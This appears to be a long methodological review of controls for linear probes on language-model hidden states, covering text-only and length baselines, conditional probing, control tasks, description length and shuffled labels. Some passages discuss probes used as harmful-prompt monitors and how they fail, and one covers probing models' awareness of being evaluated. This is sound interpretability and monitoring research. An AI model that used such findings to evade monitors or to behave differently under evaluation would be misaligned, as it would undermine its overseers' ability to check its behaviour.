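Wang and colleagues first trained classifiers on the prompt text alone to find out what their probes had learned. They used naive Bayes, which estimates how likely a prompt's words or short word sequences are in each class. Its accuracy on held-out prompts ranged from 0.84 to 1.00 and was usually above 0.95, so word counts alone could solve most of the task.

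Next, they used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each malicious prompt with something harmless, keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". These cleaned prompts are benign, but the probes classified only 8% to 37% of them as benign.

GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts, keeping their harmless meaning but changing the phrasing. The probes now classified most of them correctly:

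| Model | Source of prompts | Accuracy on originals | Cleaned | Cleaned and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

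Finally, they tested the probes on the safe prompts in XSTest, such as "How to kill a Python process". The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these as malicious.

Changing the type of probe or model made little difference. Logistic regression and a small neural network also scored 99% on held-out prompts and only about 23% to 30% on cleaned ones. Probes on models without instruction tuning generalised just as badly. Even after the first layer, where the last token has attended to the rest of the prompt only once, probes reached 94% to 98% on held-out prompts. One layer is hardly enough to work out what a request means, so probes seem to need little more than words and phrasing to do well on the held-out test.

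### How far these results go

The naive Bayes comparison shows that the datasets contain enough surface information for a high score, but not that the probes used that information. If malicious prompts always contain both harmful intent and certain words, a detector of intent and a detector of words will both score near 100%. The cleaned prompts are better evidence of what the probes used because they remove the harmful content while keeping the phrasing.

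The benign and malicious prompts also came from different sources. Alpaca's general instructions differ from the harmful requests in topic and style as well as harmfulness, so a probe could learn to recognise the source. The cleaned prompts still resemble the harmful requests they were made from, which would explain why the probes flagged them. These experiments therefore show what probes learn from this kind of training data, but not that the hidden states lack a usable representation of harm. It would be a fairer test to include cleaned prompts among the benign training examples, so that the probe could no longer rely on phrasing alone.

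The recovery after paraphrasing is hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues report results for paraphrased harmless prompts but not for paraphrased malicious ones. Their probes had already labelled most malicious prompts from new collections benign. They may do the same with any prompt whose phrasing is unfamiliar, in which case they would also miss a paraphrased request for a bomb. That would support the claim that the probes rely on phrasing, but it would also mean that their high accuracy on paraphrased harmless prompts is not evidence of better classification.

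The XSTest result can't be attributed to alarming words alone either, because "How to kill a Python process" shares both the word "kill" and the "How to" form with many malicious prompts. The cleaned prompts show that phrasing can be enough without alarming words, but no experiment in the study tests alarming words in otherwise ordinary phrasing.

Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether each prompt was harmful. The models were right 96.5% to 100% of the time on the four collections tested, including AdvBench and HarmBench. The researchers conclude that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes do not capture this knowledge. The models succeeded on collections where the probes failed, but the researchers report no such test on the cleaned prompts. The question also changes the hidden states, so the information a model uses to answer may not be available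 in the same form at the end of the original prompt.

### Alarming words in both classes

A dataset with the same alarming words in both classes gives a clearer answer, because keywords are then much less useful for telling the classes apart. XSTest, which has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, contrasts "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?". *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (October 2026) used four base models, which have had no instruction tuning, for its XSTest probes. It held out each type of safe prompt together with its unsafe counterparts, so each probe was tested on a type of prompt that was absent from its training data.

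A classifier that counted single words reached an AUROC of 0.679. The best text classifier, which counted sequences of three to five characters, reached 0.728. The probes scored 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the best text classifier on average, and beat it on every held-out group in all four models. So the probes used information that these text classifiers could not extract.

Some of that information may still concern individual words. The text classifiers had to learn the significance of every word from fewer than 450 prompts, whereas a language model already has similar vectors for words with related meanings. A probe can therefore respond to a threatening word that never appeared in its training prompts. The probe's advantage over word counts shows that the hidden states contribute something, but not how much of that depends on understanding the whole request.

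The advantage was smaller on prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench. The test compared 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful with 655 toxic ones, using probes and a text classifier trained only on XSTest. The text classifier's AUROC was 0.640:

| Base model | Probe AUROC on OR-Bench | Advantage over text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.747 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.669 | 0.03 |
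| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.702 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.840 | 0.20 |

For Llama, the uncertainty intervals of the probe and the text classifier overlap. At their default cut-off, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful, so they partly detect whether a prompt sounds harmful. The "benign" and "toxic" labels come from OR-Bench's own moderation process, so any labeling mistakes would affect these figures.

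The cut-off did not carry over between datasets either. One that flagged 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest flagged only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, although the probes still ranked toxic prompts above benign ones more often than not. A similar shift may explain part of the collapse that Wang and colleagues saw.

The choice of benign prompts changes the score just as much. When ordinary Alpaca instructions replaced the harmful-sounding benign prompts, the same probes separated the instructions from the same toxic prompts with an AUROC of 0.944 to 0.998.

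## Baselines that see only the text or its length

A text-only baseline is a classifier that predicts the same labels as the probe from the words of the text, without the hidden states. A length-only baseline uses just the number of tokens, words or characters. If either scores well, surface features are enough to predict many of the labels, and researchers should compare the probe's score with the baseline's rather than with chance. Wang and colleagues made this comparison for malicious prompts, using naive Bayes as the baseline.

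### How to run them

The researcher trains several classifiers on the same texts and labels as the probe and reports all their scores beside it.

| Input to the classifier | What it can use |
|---|---|
| Length in tokens, words and characters | Differences in length between the classes |
| Counts of words and short word sequences | Distinctive vocabulary and set phrases |
| Average of the model's input embeddings | Distinctive vocabulary, including new words that resemble those in the training texts |

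Logistic regression on length would miss the earlier case, where the two classes have the same average length but different spreads. A small decision tree would catch it because it can pick out a range of lengths.

The simplest word-count baseline is a bag of words, which records how often each word occurs and ignores the order. TF-IDF also gives rare words more weight. In its basic form, a word's value is

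count in the text × log(N/n),

where N is the number of training texts and n is the number that contain the word. With 1,000 training texts, the logarithm is 4.6 for a word found in 10 of them and 0.05 for a word found in 950. TF-IDF usually rescales each text's values to the same overall size, which removes most of the direct information about length, so it can't replace a length-only baseline.

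The embedding baseline is a probe on the model's input embeddings, before any layer has run. Unlike a baseline built on word counts, it can respond to "sobbed" after training on "wept". The researcher should average the embeddings over the text, even if the probe being tested uses the last token, because the last token's embedding carries no information about the other words.

All the classifiers need the same training and test split, and related texts should stay on the same side of it. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) probed language models for whether a German text was written by a person or an AI. Laubrock kept each human text in the same cross-validation fold as the AI versions made from it, so no classifier could do well by recognising the topic.

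A researcher who tunes the probe should tune the baselines too. Choosing the probe's layer is also tuning, and it can inflate the score. If 29 layers were equally good and their errors on 800 test texts were independent, the best would score about 3.5 points above the average by chance. Real layers make similar errors, so the inflation is smaller, but it is still better to choose the layer without using the test texts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* chooses each layer using only the training groups.

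The amount of training data also affects how well a text-only baseline performs. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a TF-IDF classifier for toxic text had an AUROC of 0.836 with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000. A probe's lead over word counts on a small dataset may therefore shrink as the dataset grows.

### Ten emotions

Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, report several of these baselines for an emotion probe. They took 4,000 short descriptions of situations from the crowdsourced EmpatheticDialogues dataset, 400 for each of ten emotions. They ran each description through Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and averaged the hidden states over its tokens, leaving out the start token. They chose layer 11 by cross-validation on 3,200 of the descriptions and tested on the other 800.

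| Classifier | Accuracy | Points above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0% | 0 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% | 0.6 |
| Probe on input embeddings | 54.5% | 44.5 |
| TF-IDF | 54.6% | 44.6 |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6% | 53.6 |

The probe scores 53.6 points above chance, but a classifier that sees only word counts scores 44.6 points above chance, or 83% of the probe's margin. The classifier can use words that name the feeling, as in "I was scared when I saw a mountain lion", and words that suggest it through the topic, as in "Passing of my mother", which is labeled "devastated".

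The probe's lead of 9.0 points amounts to 72 of the 800 test texts. Sampling error on a gap like this is at most about 2.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The probe also doesn't need more data than TF-IDF. With a quarter of the training texts, it reached 58.7%, still above TF-IDF with all of them.

The scores of the embedding probe and TF-IDF differ by one test text, so similarity between word vectors gave no overall advantage here. The 9 points come from something the layers compute by combining words, which could be the emotion, but also a phrase or a negation. It could also be length, since Bollepally and colleagues did not run a length-only baseline and their examples range from 4 to more than 20 words.

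An average over ten emotions also hides large differences between them. In separate tests on pairs of emotions, where guessing gives 50%, the probe distinguished "lonely" from "furious" with 98.8% accuracy, compared with 92.7% for TF-IDF. On "devastated" and "sad", the probe scored 75.5% and TF-IDF scored 66.7%. On "afraid" and "terrified", TF-IDF was slightly ahead, with 61.4% to the probe's 60.3%. The 63.6% is therefore poor evidence that the model distinguishes fear from terror by anything more than vocabulary.

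*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) found a similar exception when it probed three models for the kind of reasoning step in a passage. The probes beat the best word-count classifier overall, but not on decomposition (breaking a problem into parts), which tends to come with stock phrases. Baselines are worth reporting for each class as well as on average.

### Bloom's taxonomy and a check on length

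In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026) probed for the kind of thinking a question demands. They used Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from education with six levels: Remember, Understand, Apply, Analyze, Evaluate and Create. Their dataset had 188 questions per level, and they trained probes on the last token's hidden state in four models.

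The probes reached about 90% accuracy, compared with 16.7% for guessing. A TF-IDF classifier scored 73%, which is not surprising because each level has typical verbs, such as "define" for Remember and "design" for Create. A classifier on sentence embeddings (whole-sentence vectors from a separate model) scored 62%. Raimondi and Gabbrielli conclude that wording alone does not fully explain the probes' accuracy.

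The 17-point lead over TF-IDF supports that conclusion if "wording" means word counts. It is weaker evidence that the models represent levels of thinking. For Qwen3-4B, one of the four models, the probe passed 90% after only two layers, which suggests that simple combinations of words may be enough to predict the level. The questions also came from two sources, computer science students' queries and an educational question set with multiple-choice items. The researchers balanced the number of questions per level, but if one source supplied more of the Create questions, for example, a probe could improve its score by detecting the source.

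For length, they ran a significance test instead of a baseline. The test gave p = 0.053, and no two levels differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. They took this to mean that length was approximately balanced and unlikely to drive the probes' accuracy.

A p-value of 0.053 means that if the levels really had equal lengths, differences at least this large would appear in 5.3% of samples. This is not evidence that the lengths are equal. The p-value also depends on the number of questions. With twice as many and the same differences in length, it would fall below 0.001, although length would be no more useful to a probe than before.

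The published figures allow a rough estimate of how well length predicts the level. For the usual tests, p = 0.053 with 1,128 questions means that the level accounts for about 1% of the variation in length. The standard deviation is 5.5 words, so a level's average length is typically about half a word from the overall average. If lengths are normally distributed with equal spreads, differences of this size could raise accuracy from 16.7% to at most about 19%.

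Raimondi and Gabbrielli are probably right that average length contributes little, but the p-value doesn't establish this. A length-only baseline on the same folds would have directly measured how well length predicts the level. It could also have detected differences between levels whose lengths have similar averages but different spreads, which a test of averages would miss.

### Conditional probing

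Subtracting a baseline's score from the probe's can understate what the hidden states contain. If the hidden states carried exactly the information that the words lack and little else, a probe on them would score below the baseline even though they add information.

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) proposes training one probe on the baseline's input B alone and another on B joined to the hidden states H, then subtracting the first score from the second. Because both probes have access to B, the difference measures only what H adds.

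They define the score in terms of usable information, which is the information that a chosen family of classifiers, such as linear ones, can extract. Let L(X) be the lowest average of −log₂ p that any classifier in the family can reach with input X, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label. The usable information in X about the label Y, written I(X → Y), is the amount by which X lowers this loss compared with having no input. The information that H adds to B is then

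I(H → Y | B) = I(B, H → Y) − I(B → Y) = L(B) − L(B, H).

For example, suppose a dataset has equal numbers of grief and neutral texts, so guessing has a cross-entropy loss of 1 bit per text. In 80% of the texts, at least one word reveals the label, and in the other 20% the words give no information about it. Suppose also that the hidden states encode the label only for that 20%.

| Input | Average loss | Accuracy |
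|---|---|---|
| Words (B) | 0.2 bits | 90% |
| Hidden states (H) | 0.8 bits | 60% |
| Both | 0 bits | 100% |

In the ordinary comparison, a probe on the hidden states scores 30 points lower than a baseline that sees only the words. Conditional probing measures how much the loss falls when the hidden states H are added to the word baseline B. Here L(B) − L(B, H) = 0.2 bits, which is all the loss that remained with the words alone.

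Hewitt and colleagues applied conditional probing to parts of speech, with each word's own embedding as the baseline. In the ordinary comparison, the second layer of ELMo, an older language model, had 0.04 bits less information about parts of speech than the first. With conditional probing, the difference was 0.02 bits. In RoBERTa, information about parts of speech seemed to fade in the later layers, but the information not available from the word itself lasted into much deeper layers. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning on the embeddings did not change the pattern across RoBERTa's layers.

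The measured added information can be negative, especially with few labels, although in theory it can't be, because the classifier can ignore H. Joining thousands of word counts to thousands of hidden dimensions gives the classifier many more ways to overfit a few hundred texts. A researcher with a small dataset could use the text-only baseline's predicted score as B instead of all its word counts, as long as each text's score comes from a classifier that wasn't trained on that text.

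### If the probe only matches the baseline

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model if and only if it beats both a classifier that uses only the prompt text and the score for always guessing the most common class. The second comparison matters for unbalanced data such as Laubrock's chat messages, where always guessing "AI" is right for 239 of the 300.

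The rule is too strict for probes that score below the baseline. In the numerical example, the hidden states would fail it even though they carry information that the words lack. A tie is also ambiguous because, as with the malicious prompts, the concept and the words may predict the label equally well.

The two classifiers' errors can provide more evidence. If each were right 90% of the time and they made independent mistakes on two equally common classes, they would agree on 82% of the texts. Agreement close to 100% would suggest that they rely on the same cue, or at least on cues that fail on the same texts.

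Another option is to test the probe and the text baseline on a dataset where the words no longer predict the label. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* trained a TF-IDF classifier on the same synthetic conversations as its probes. The classifier did much worse than the probe on the evaluation datasets, so the probe must have learned something that transfers better than word counts. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* warns that scores on the standard test overstate how robust TF-IDF is.

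A strong text-only baseline isn't a problem for some concepts, such as whether a text is AI-written. Word choice is part of what makes a text sound AI-written, so word counts are bound to predict authorship. Laubrock's classifiers on word sequences separated human from AI texts well, as did the probes. The models' own answers separated them poorly and often ranked them the wrong way round. The text-only baseline was useful here because it showed that the texts contained information that the models' answers did not reflect.

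### If the probe beats the baseline

When a probe outperforms the baseline, the hidden states make something available that the baseline could not extract, but this is not necessarily the target concept. In *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations*, Kokot and Poelman (2025) compared probes of Glot500-m, a multilingual encoder, with a TF-IDF baseline that received the same tokens as the model. The task was to distinguish yes/no questions from questions with words like "who" or "when" in seven languages.

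| Language | Best TF-IDF classifier | Best probe |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 97.4% | 85.7% |
| English | 83.6% | 97.3% |
| Finnish | 87.2% | 94.5% |
| Indonesian | 67.3% | 80.9% |
| Japanese | 64.1% | 82.6% |
| Korean | 73.6% | 76.4% |
| Russian | 86.4% | 97.3% |

The probe beat the bag-of-words baseline in six languages, though in Korean it led by only a few test questions. Arabic was the exception, possibly because it marks yes/no questions with a distinctive particle that a word counter can find. In English, word order often distinguishes a question from a statement. For example, "Is it raining?" and "It is raining" contain the same words. A probe that picks up word order will beat a bag of words here, and that advantage is legitimate because word order is part of the grammar of questions. In a probe for grief or harmfulness, the same advantage could come from a phrase that happens to be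 common in one class.

Kokot and Poelman's probes also predicted a question's token count much more accurately than TF-IDF models did. The lowest squared error on a normalised scale was 0.004 for the probes and 0.032 for the TF-IDF models. A probe can therefore beat TF-IDF on a concept just by capturing length more accurately, and detecting this requires a length-only baseline or a conditional probe with length in B.

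*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) did test length separately. The paper trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to distinguish test prompts from prompts in real use. On the main dataset, the chosen probe had an AUROC of 0.816, while prompt length scored 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598. By the formula given earlier, a length score of 0.584 corresponds to a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations between the average lengths of the two kinds of prompt.

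Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness "rather than simply exploiting spurious correlations". The baselines support only the narrower claim that ranking prompts by length alone, or by special characters alone, cannot account for the probe's score. The probe could still be relying on vocabulary, since neither baseline uses the prompts' words. They also noticed that prompts the probe classified as tests often had more structured or formatted elements, which a count of special characters captures only partly.

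### Learning from neighbouring words

Probes for grammar typically take one word's hidden state as input and predict the word's grammatical role. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, argue that such a probe may succeed simply because the hidden state contains the neighbouring words and the probe learns the grammar from those. They argue that the usual baselines can't rule this out, although researchers tend to conclude from a probe's success that the model has worked out the grammar.

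To test whether this was possible, they trained small neural networks to predict a word's neighbours from its hidden state alone, choosing from a vocabulary of 8,282 words. From BERT's best layers, the networks predicted the next word with 62% accuracy and the previous word with 51%. Accuracy was 24% for words two places away and 15% for words three places away. Before the first layer, where a word's vector doesn't yet depend on its context, accuracy was at most 12% for any neighbour.

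Kunz and Kuhlmann then reviewed the common baselines. Random word vectors and random labels test only how well a probe can memorise. Input embeddings contain no information about neighbouring words, so a probe on the hidden states can beat them by using that information alone. A network with random weights does mix in information about neighbouring words, but a trained network may simply preserve it better. They concluded that none of these baselines can establish that the hidden states encode grammar.

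Limiting the probe's power or training data did not settle the question either, although such a probe might be expected to succeed only if the model has already extracted the relevant information. In their experiments, BERT's input embeddings predicted the type of grammatical link better than its sixth layer did with up to 1,024 training examples. The sixth layer did better only with more data. The number of inputs to the probe also mattered. When they doubled the size of ELMo's word vectors by joining each to a copy of itself, the vectors overtook the first layer on small training sets, although the copies added no information.

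The same objection applies to probes for whole texts. If each hidden state contains information about neighbouring words, the average of those states contains information about which words stood next to each other. A probe trained on this average can beat a bag-of-words baseline by detecting short phrases. Adding word pairs and longer sequences to the baseline reduces this advantage, but with little training data most sequences are too rare for the classifier to learn from.

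*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* replies that there is no difference between extracting grammar and learning it, and argues against limiting the probe. Kunz and Kuhlmann partly agree, accepting that results from limited probes can only show how easy a task is to learn from the hidden states. They recommend comparing that ease across training sizes instead of making claims about structure.

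Another reply is that ease of learning is exactly what probing should measure. In *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, Hewitt argues that a system "knows exactly what it makes easier to predict". He imagines two boxes that process hard logic puzzles. One outputs the solution in a simple unknown code, and the other outputs a unique number for each puzzle. Both outputs determine the solution, but only the coded one makes it easier to find. On this view, a model knows grammar if its hidden states make grammar easier to predict than the input does, whether or not it has stored grammar as such.

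This answers the objection if the goal is to learn what is easy to extract from a model. It helps less with a claim about a particular concept, because the hidden states may make a confound easier to extract rather than the concept.

Conditional probing offers a more direct test, because the researcher can include the neighbouring words in B. Hewitt and colleagues conditioned only on the word's own embedding, so their results don't rule out that the probe used neighbouring words. Even with neighbours in B, a linear probe might be unable to use a combination of words that the model has already encoded in H. A more powerful text classifier could use it, but a sufficiently powerful one would also learn to recognise grief. To isolate the concept, a text-only baseline would have to capture every confound without capturing the concept, and researchers have no general way to build one.

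## Random labels and directions without content

Another group of controls keeps the hidden states and replaces the labels, or the probe's direction, with random ones. A probe that does nearly as well on random labels can fit almost any labels, so its score on the real ones is weak evidence about the model. Some of the most common controls in this group can't detect a confound.

### Control tasks and selectivity

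Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether high accuracy on part-of-speech tagging reflects the hidden states or the probe's own ability to memorise words. They gave each distinct word a random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as the 45 real tags. A word keeps its tag wherever it occurs, so if "cat" gets the adverb tag, it counts as an adverb in every training and test sentence. To learn these tags, a probe has to recognise each word from its hidden state and remember its tag. It can only guess the tags of test words that weren't in the training data.

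They call this a control task, and define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Their main results come from the first layer of ELMo:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

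The larger network is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe, and that lead could easily come from its much greater ability to memorise arbitrary tags. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy and raised selectivity by 12 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did not reliably help, although it was then the most popular way to restrain a probe.

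Selectivity can be negative. One task is to find the word that each word in a sentence depends on. Its control randomly assigns each distinct word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last. A network with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real links and 93.0% on the control.

Low selectivity does not prove that a probe memorised the real task. A probe may learn grammar when the tags are grammatical and memorise only when the labels are random. The control task measures how well the probe can memorise, which is why Hewitt and Liang recommend it for choosing between probes and interpreting their accuracy.

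Their method needs some adjustment for probes that label whole texts. It works because the same words occur in the training and test sentences, so memorised tags are useful at test time. If every text gets its own random label, nothing the probe memorises helps with new texts, and its held-out accuracy will be near 50% however powerful it is. A closer equivalent would assign random labels by topic, or by something else that texts share. All texts about hospitals might get one label and all texts about travel the other. The control accuracy would then measure how easily the probe can learn topics.

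### Why a probe can fit any labels

Random labels are easy to fit when the hidden states have more dimensions than there are texts. A linear probe has *d* weights and an offset, so it has d + 1 numbers to adjust. To fit *n* training texts exactly, it must satisfy *n* equations,

w·hᵢ + b = yᵢ,

where yᵢ is +1 for one label and −1 for the other. If n is at most d + 1 and the texts' vectors are in general position, these equations have a solution for every possible choice of labels. In two dimensions, for example, a straight line can separate any three points that don't lie on one line, whichever labels they have. With four points this can fail, as when opposite corners of a square share a label.

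A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 dimensions can perfectly fit any labelling of 400 texts. It can also fit many labellings of much larger sets, because a classifier needs only the right sign for each text, not an exact value. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that half of all possible labellings of 2(d + 1) points in general position in d dimensions are linearly separable, which for this model means 8,194 texts.

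Perfect accuracy on the training texts is therefore not evidence that the model represents the property being probed. On held-out texts, a probe trained on random labels averages 50%, but scores on small test sets vary widely by chance. With 40 test texts, such a probe gets at least 65% right about 4% of the time, and more often if the researcher tries many layers and reports the best. Running the whole procedure with random labels, including the choice of layer, shows how high a score chance alone can produce.

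### Counting the effort as well as the accuracy

Hewitt and Liang had to search for probe settings with high selectivity. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose a measure that makes this search unnecessary. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send the labels to Bob in as few bits as possible. Without a probe, each label takes log₂K bits, where K is the number of classes. With a probe that gives the correct label a probability of p, it takes −log₂p bits, which is close to zero when p is close to 1.

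Bob would also need the probe, so its cost has to count too. In the online version of the method, Alice sends a small first block of labels at full price. Both then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total is

L = t₁log₂K − Σᵢ log₂pᵢ(labels in block i + 1),

where t₁ is the size of the first block and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks.

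For example, suppose there are 1,000 labels of two kinds, sent in blocks of 100, 100, 300 and 500. The first block takes 100 bits. If the labels follow a simple rule, the probe might need 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 bits per label for the remaining blocks, for a total of 240 bits. If it has to memorise the labels word by word, it might need 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 bits per label, for a total of 420. Both probes predict the last block equally well, but the one that memorises needs far more examples to reach that level.

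Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's data, using a network with two hidden layers. Each pair in the table gives the real tags first and the random tags second:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Online code length (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% and 96.3% | 173 and 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% and 91.9% | 96 and 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% and 89.4% | 115 and 717 |

At layer 0, before the model has used any context, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the real tags still have the shorter code. A second version of the method, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, gave similar results, and code lengths were stable across ten probe settings.

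Description length is good at distinguishing a general rule from a memorised list, but a confound can be a general rule too. "Long texts are about grief" is a very simple rule, and a probe could learn it from very few examples, so the code would be short even if the model had no representation of grief.

### Do random tags test only the probe?

Hewitt and Liang assume that control accuracy depends on the probe alone, since a model can't have learned tags that researchers made up after it was trained. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this assumption on GPT-2. They ran the same control task on the trained model and on a copy with random weights, using two ordinary probes and their own method, which trains a sequence of vectors to place in front of the text so that the model itself outputs the tag.

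| Method | Trained model: real tags | Trained model: random tags | Untrained model: real tags | Untrained model: random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |
| Small neural network | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |

Control accuracy depends on the model as well as the probe. It was 13 points lower with the logistic regression probe and 24 points lower with the neural network probe when the model was untrained. A likely reason is that the word determines its random tag, and a trained model's hidden states make the word easier to identify.

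The two controls also led to opposite conclusions about prompting. On the trained model, prompting had the lowest selectivity of the three methods, which suggests it memorises the most. On the untrained model, its accuracy was barely above the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag, which suggests it learns the least by itself.

Selectivity therefore depends on both how well the probe memorises and how clearly the hidden states identify each word, which complicates comparisons between layers. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (26.0 and 31.4). They suggest that words are easier to identify in the first layer, which may explain the slightly higher accuracy there. Newer models show a similar trend. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed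 25 models, including Llama-3.1-8B, for a word's dictionary form and for its inflection, such as tense or number. Linear classifiers recovered the dictionary form with 80% to 100% accuracy in the first layers and did worse in later ones, while accuracy on inflection stayed above 90% for most languages. Selectivity for inflection could therefore rise with depth simply because words become harder to identify.

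When vocabulary is a possible confound, the control accuracy is useful on its own, because a high value means the probe can identify words.

### What plain shuffling misses

For whole texts, researchers usually shuffle the labels instead of building a control task. They keep the same number of grief and neutral labels but assign them to the texts at random, train a new probe, and repeat. If the probe trained on the true labels scores much higher than those trained on shuffled labels, they conclude that the result isn't due to chance.

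That conclusion is correct, but shuffling breaks the link between the label and everything else about the text, including its length. In the earlier example, length alone gives an AUROC of 0.76. With 100 texts of each kind, random rankings give a mean AUROC of 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04, so a probe that used only length would score more than six standard deviations above chance.

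Bollepally and colleagues' emotion probe, for example, beat the shuffled labels by 53 points, but word counts alone came within 9 points of it. Beating the shuffled labels ruled out luck and errors in the procedure, such as choosing a layer by its test score, but not the possibility that the probe relied on vocabulary.

### Shuffling within bins

A researcher can control for a confound by shuffling labels only among texts that share it. For length, this means sorting the texts into bins of similar length and shuffling the labels within each bin. The shuffle preserves the relation between length and label but removes the relation between the label and other properties within a bin.

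Suppose 20% of 200 short texts and 80% of 200 long texts are about grief. A probe that answers "grief" for every long text and "not grief" for every short one is right 80% of the time. Shuffling the labels across all 400 texts lowers its accuracy to 50%, so it seems to have a selectivity of 30 points. Shuffling the labels within each length bin leaves 80% of the long texts labeled "grief", so a new probe can learn the same rule and score about 80% again. The selectivity is then zero, which is the correct value for a rule that uses only length.

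Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used this approach to control for position. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B solve problems step by step and recorded the hidden state at each token the models wrote. They then copied each state into another run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. If the model now answered correctly, they labelled the state "recovering", and otherwise "failed". They trained probes to predict these labels on 25 tasks. Earlier states recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position in the solution.

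They ran two controls. One gives all states at the same position a single random label, as Hewitt and Liang did for words. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves the success rate there. The table gives average AUROCs over the 25 tasks:

| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
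| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The first control measures how well a probe can recognise positions, and the second measures how much recognising them helps it predict the real labels. Position contributes little here. The real probes beat the within-position control on every task for both models, by 0.284 and 0.263 on average. The smallest difference was 0.042, for Qwen on a task about causal judgement, where the real probe was hardly better than guessing.

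This control doesn't establish what information the probes use. Shuffling labels within a position also changes which questions have recovering states, so a probe that detects easy questions would outperform the control. The control probes reused the regularisation strength chosen for the real labels. Shuffled labels are noisier and may need stronger regularisation, in which case the control scores are somewhat too low and the selectivity too high.

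*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) controlled for several properties at once, although it probed a model's weights rather than its hidden states. A language model ends with a matrix that has one row for each token in its vocabulary, and the match between a row and the last hidden state gives that token's score as the next word. The researchers trained probes on the rows of Pythia-160M to recognise 35 categories of meaning, such as nouns for animals. Tokens in a category might also be unusually common or short, so the researchers shuffled the labels within bins of tokens matched on frequency, character count, row size, token type, and whether the token starts with a space.

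After 512 training steps, the probes for 33 of the 35 categories scored above the 95th percentile of each of two controls, one with shuffled labels and one with random sets of tokens from the same bins. After 1,000 steps, all 35 did. By the end of the model's training, the probes had a median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.874.

One of these categories still had a confound that the bins did not cover. The vocabulary contains variants of the same word, such as "dog" and "Dog", and the original split by He and colleagues could put one in the training set and the other in the test set. When they kept all variants of a word together, the median fell only to 0.841, but the category of nouns for relations dropped to 0.500, which is chance. The probe's original score on that category had come from recognising variants of training words. The shuffled labels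 could not reveal this, because shuffling labelled "dog" and "Dog" separately and so removed the pattern that the probe was using.

### How many shuffles, and how wide a bin

He and colleagues used 20 shuffles per category, which limits how strong the statistical evidence can be. If *b* of *B* shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, the p-value is

p = (1 + b)/(1 + B).

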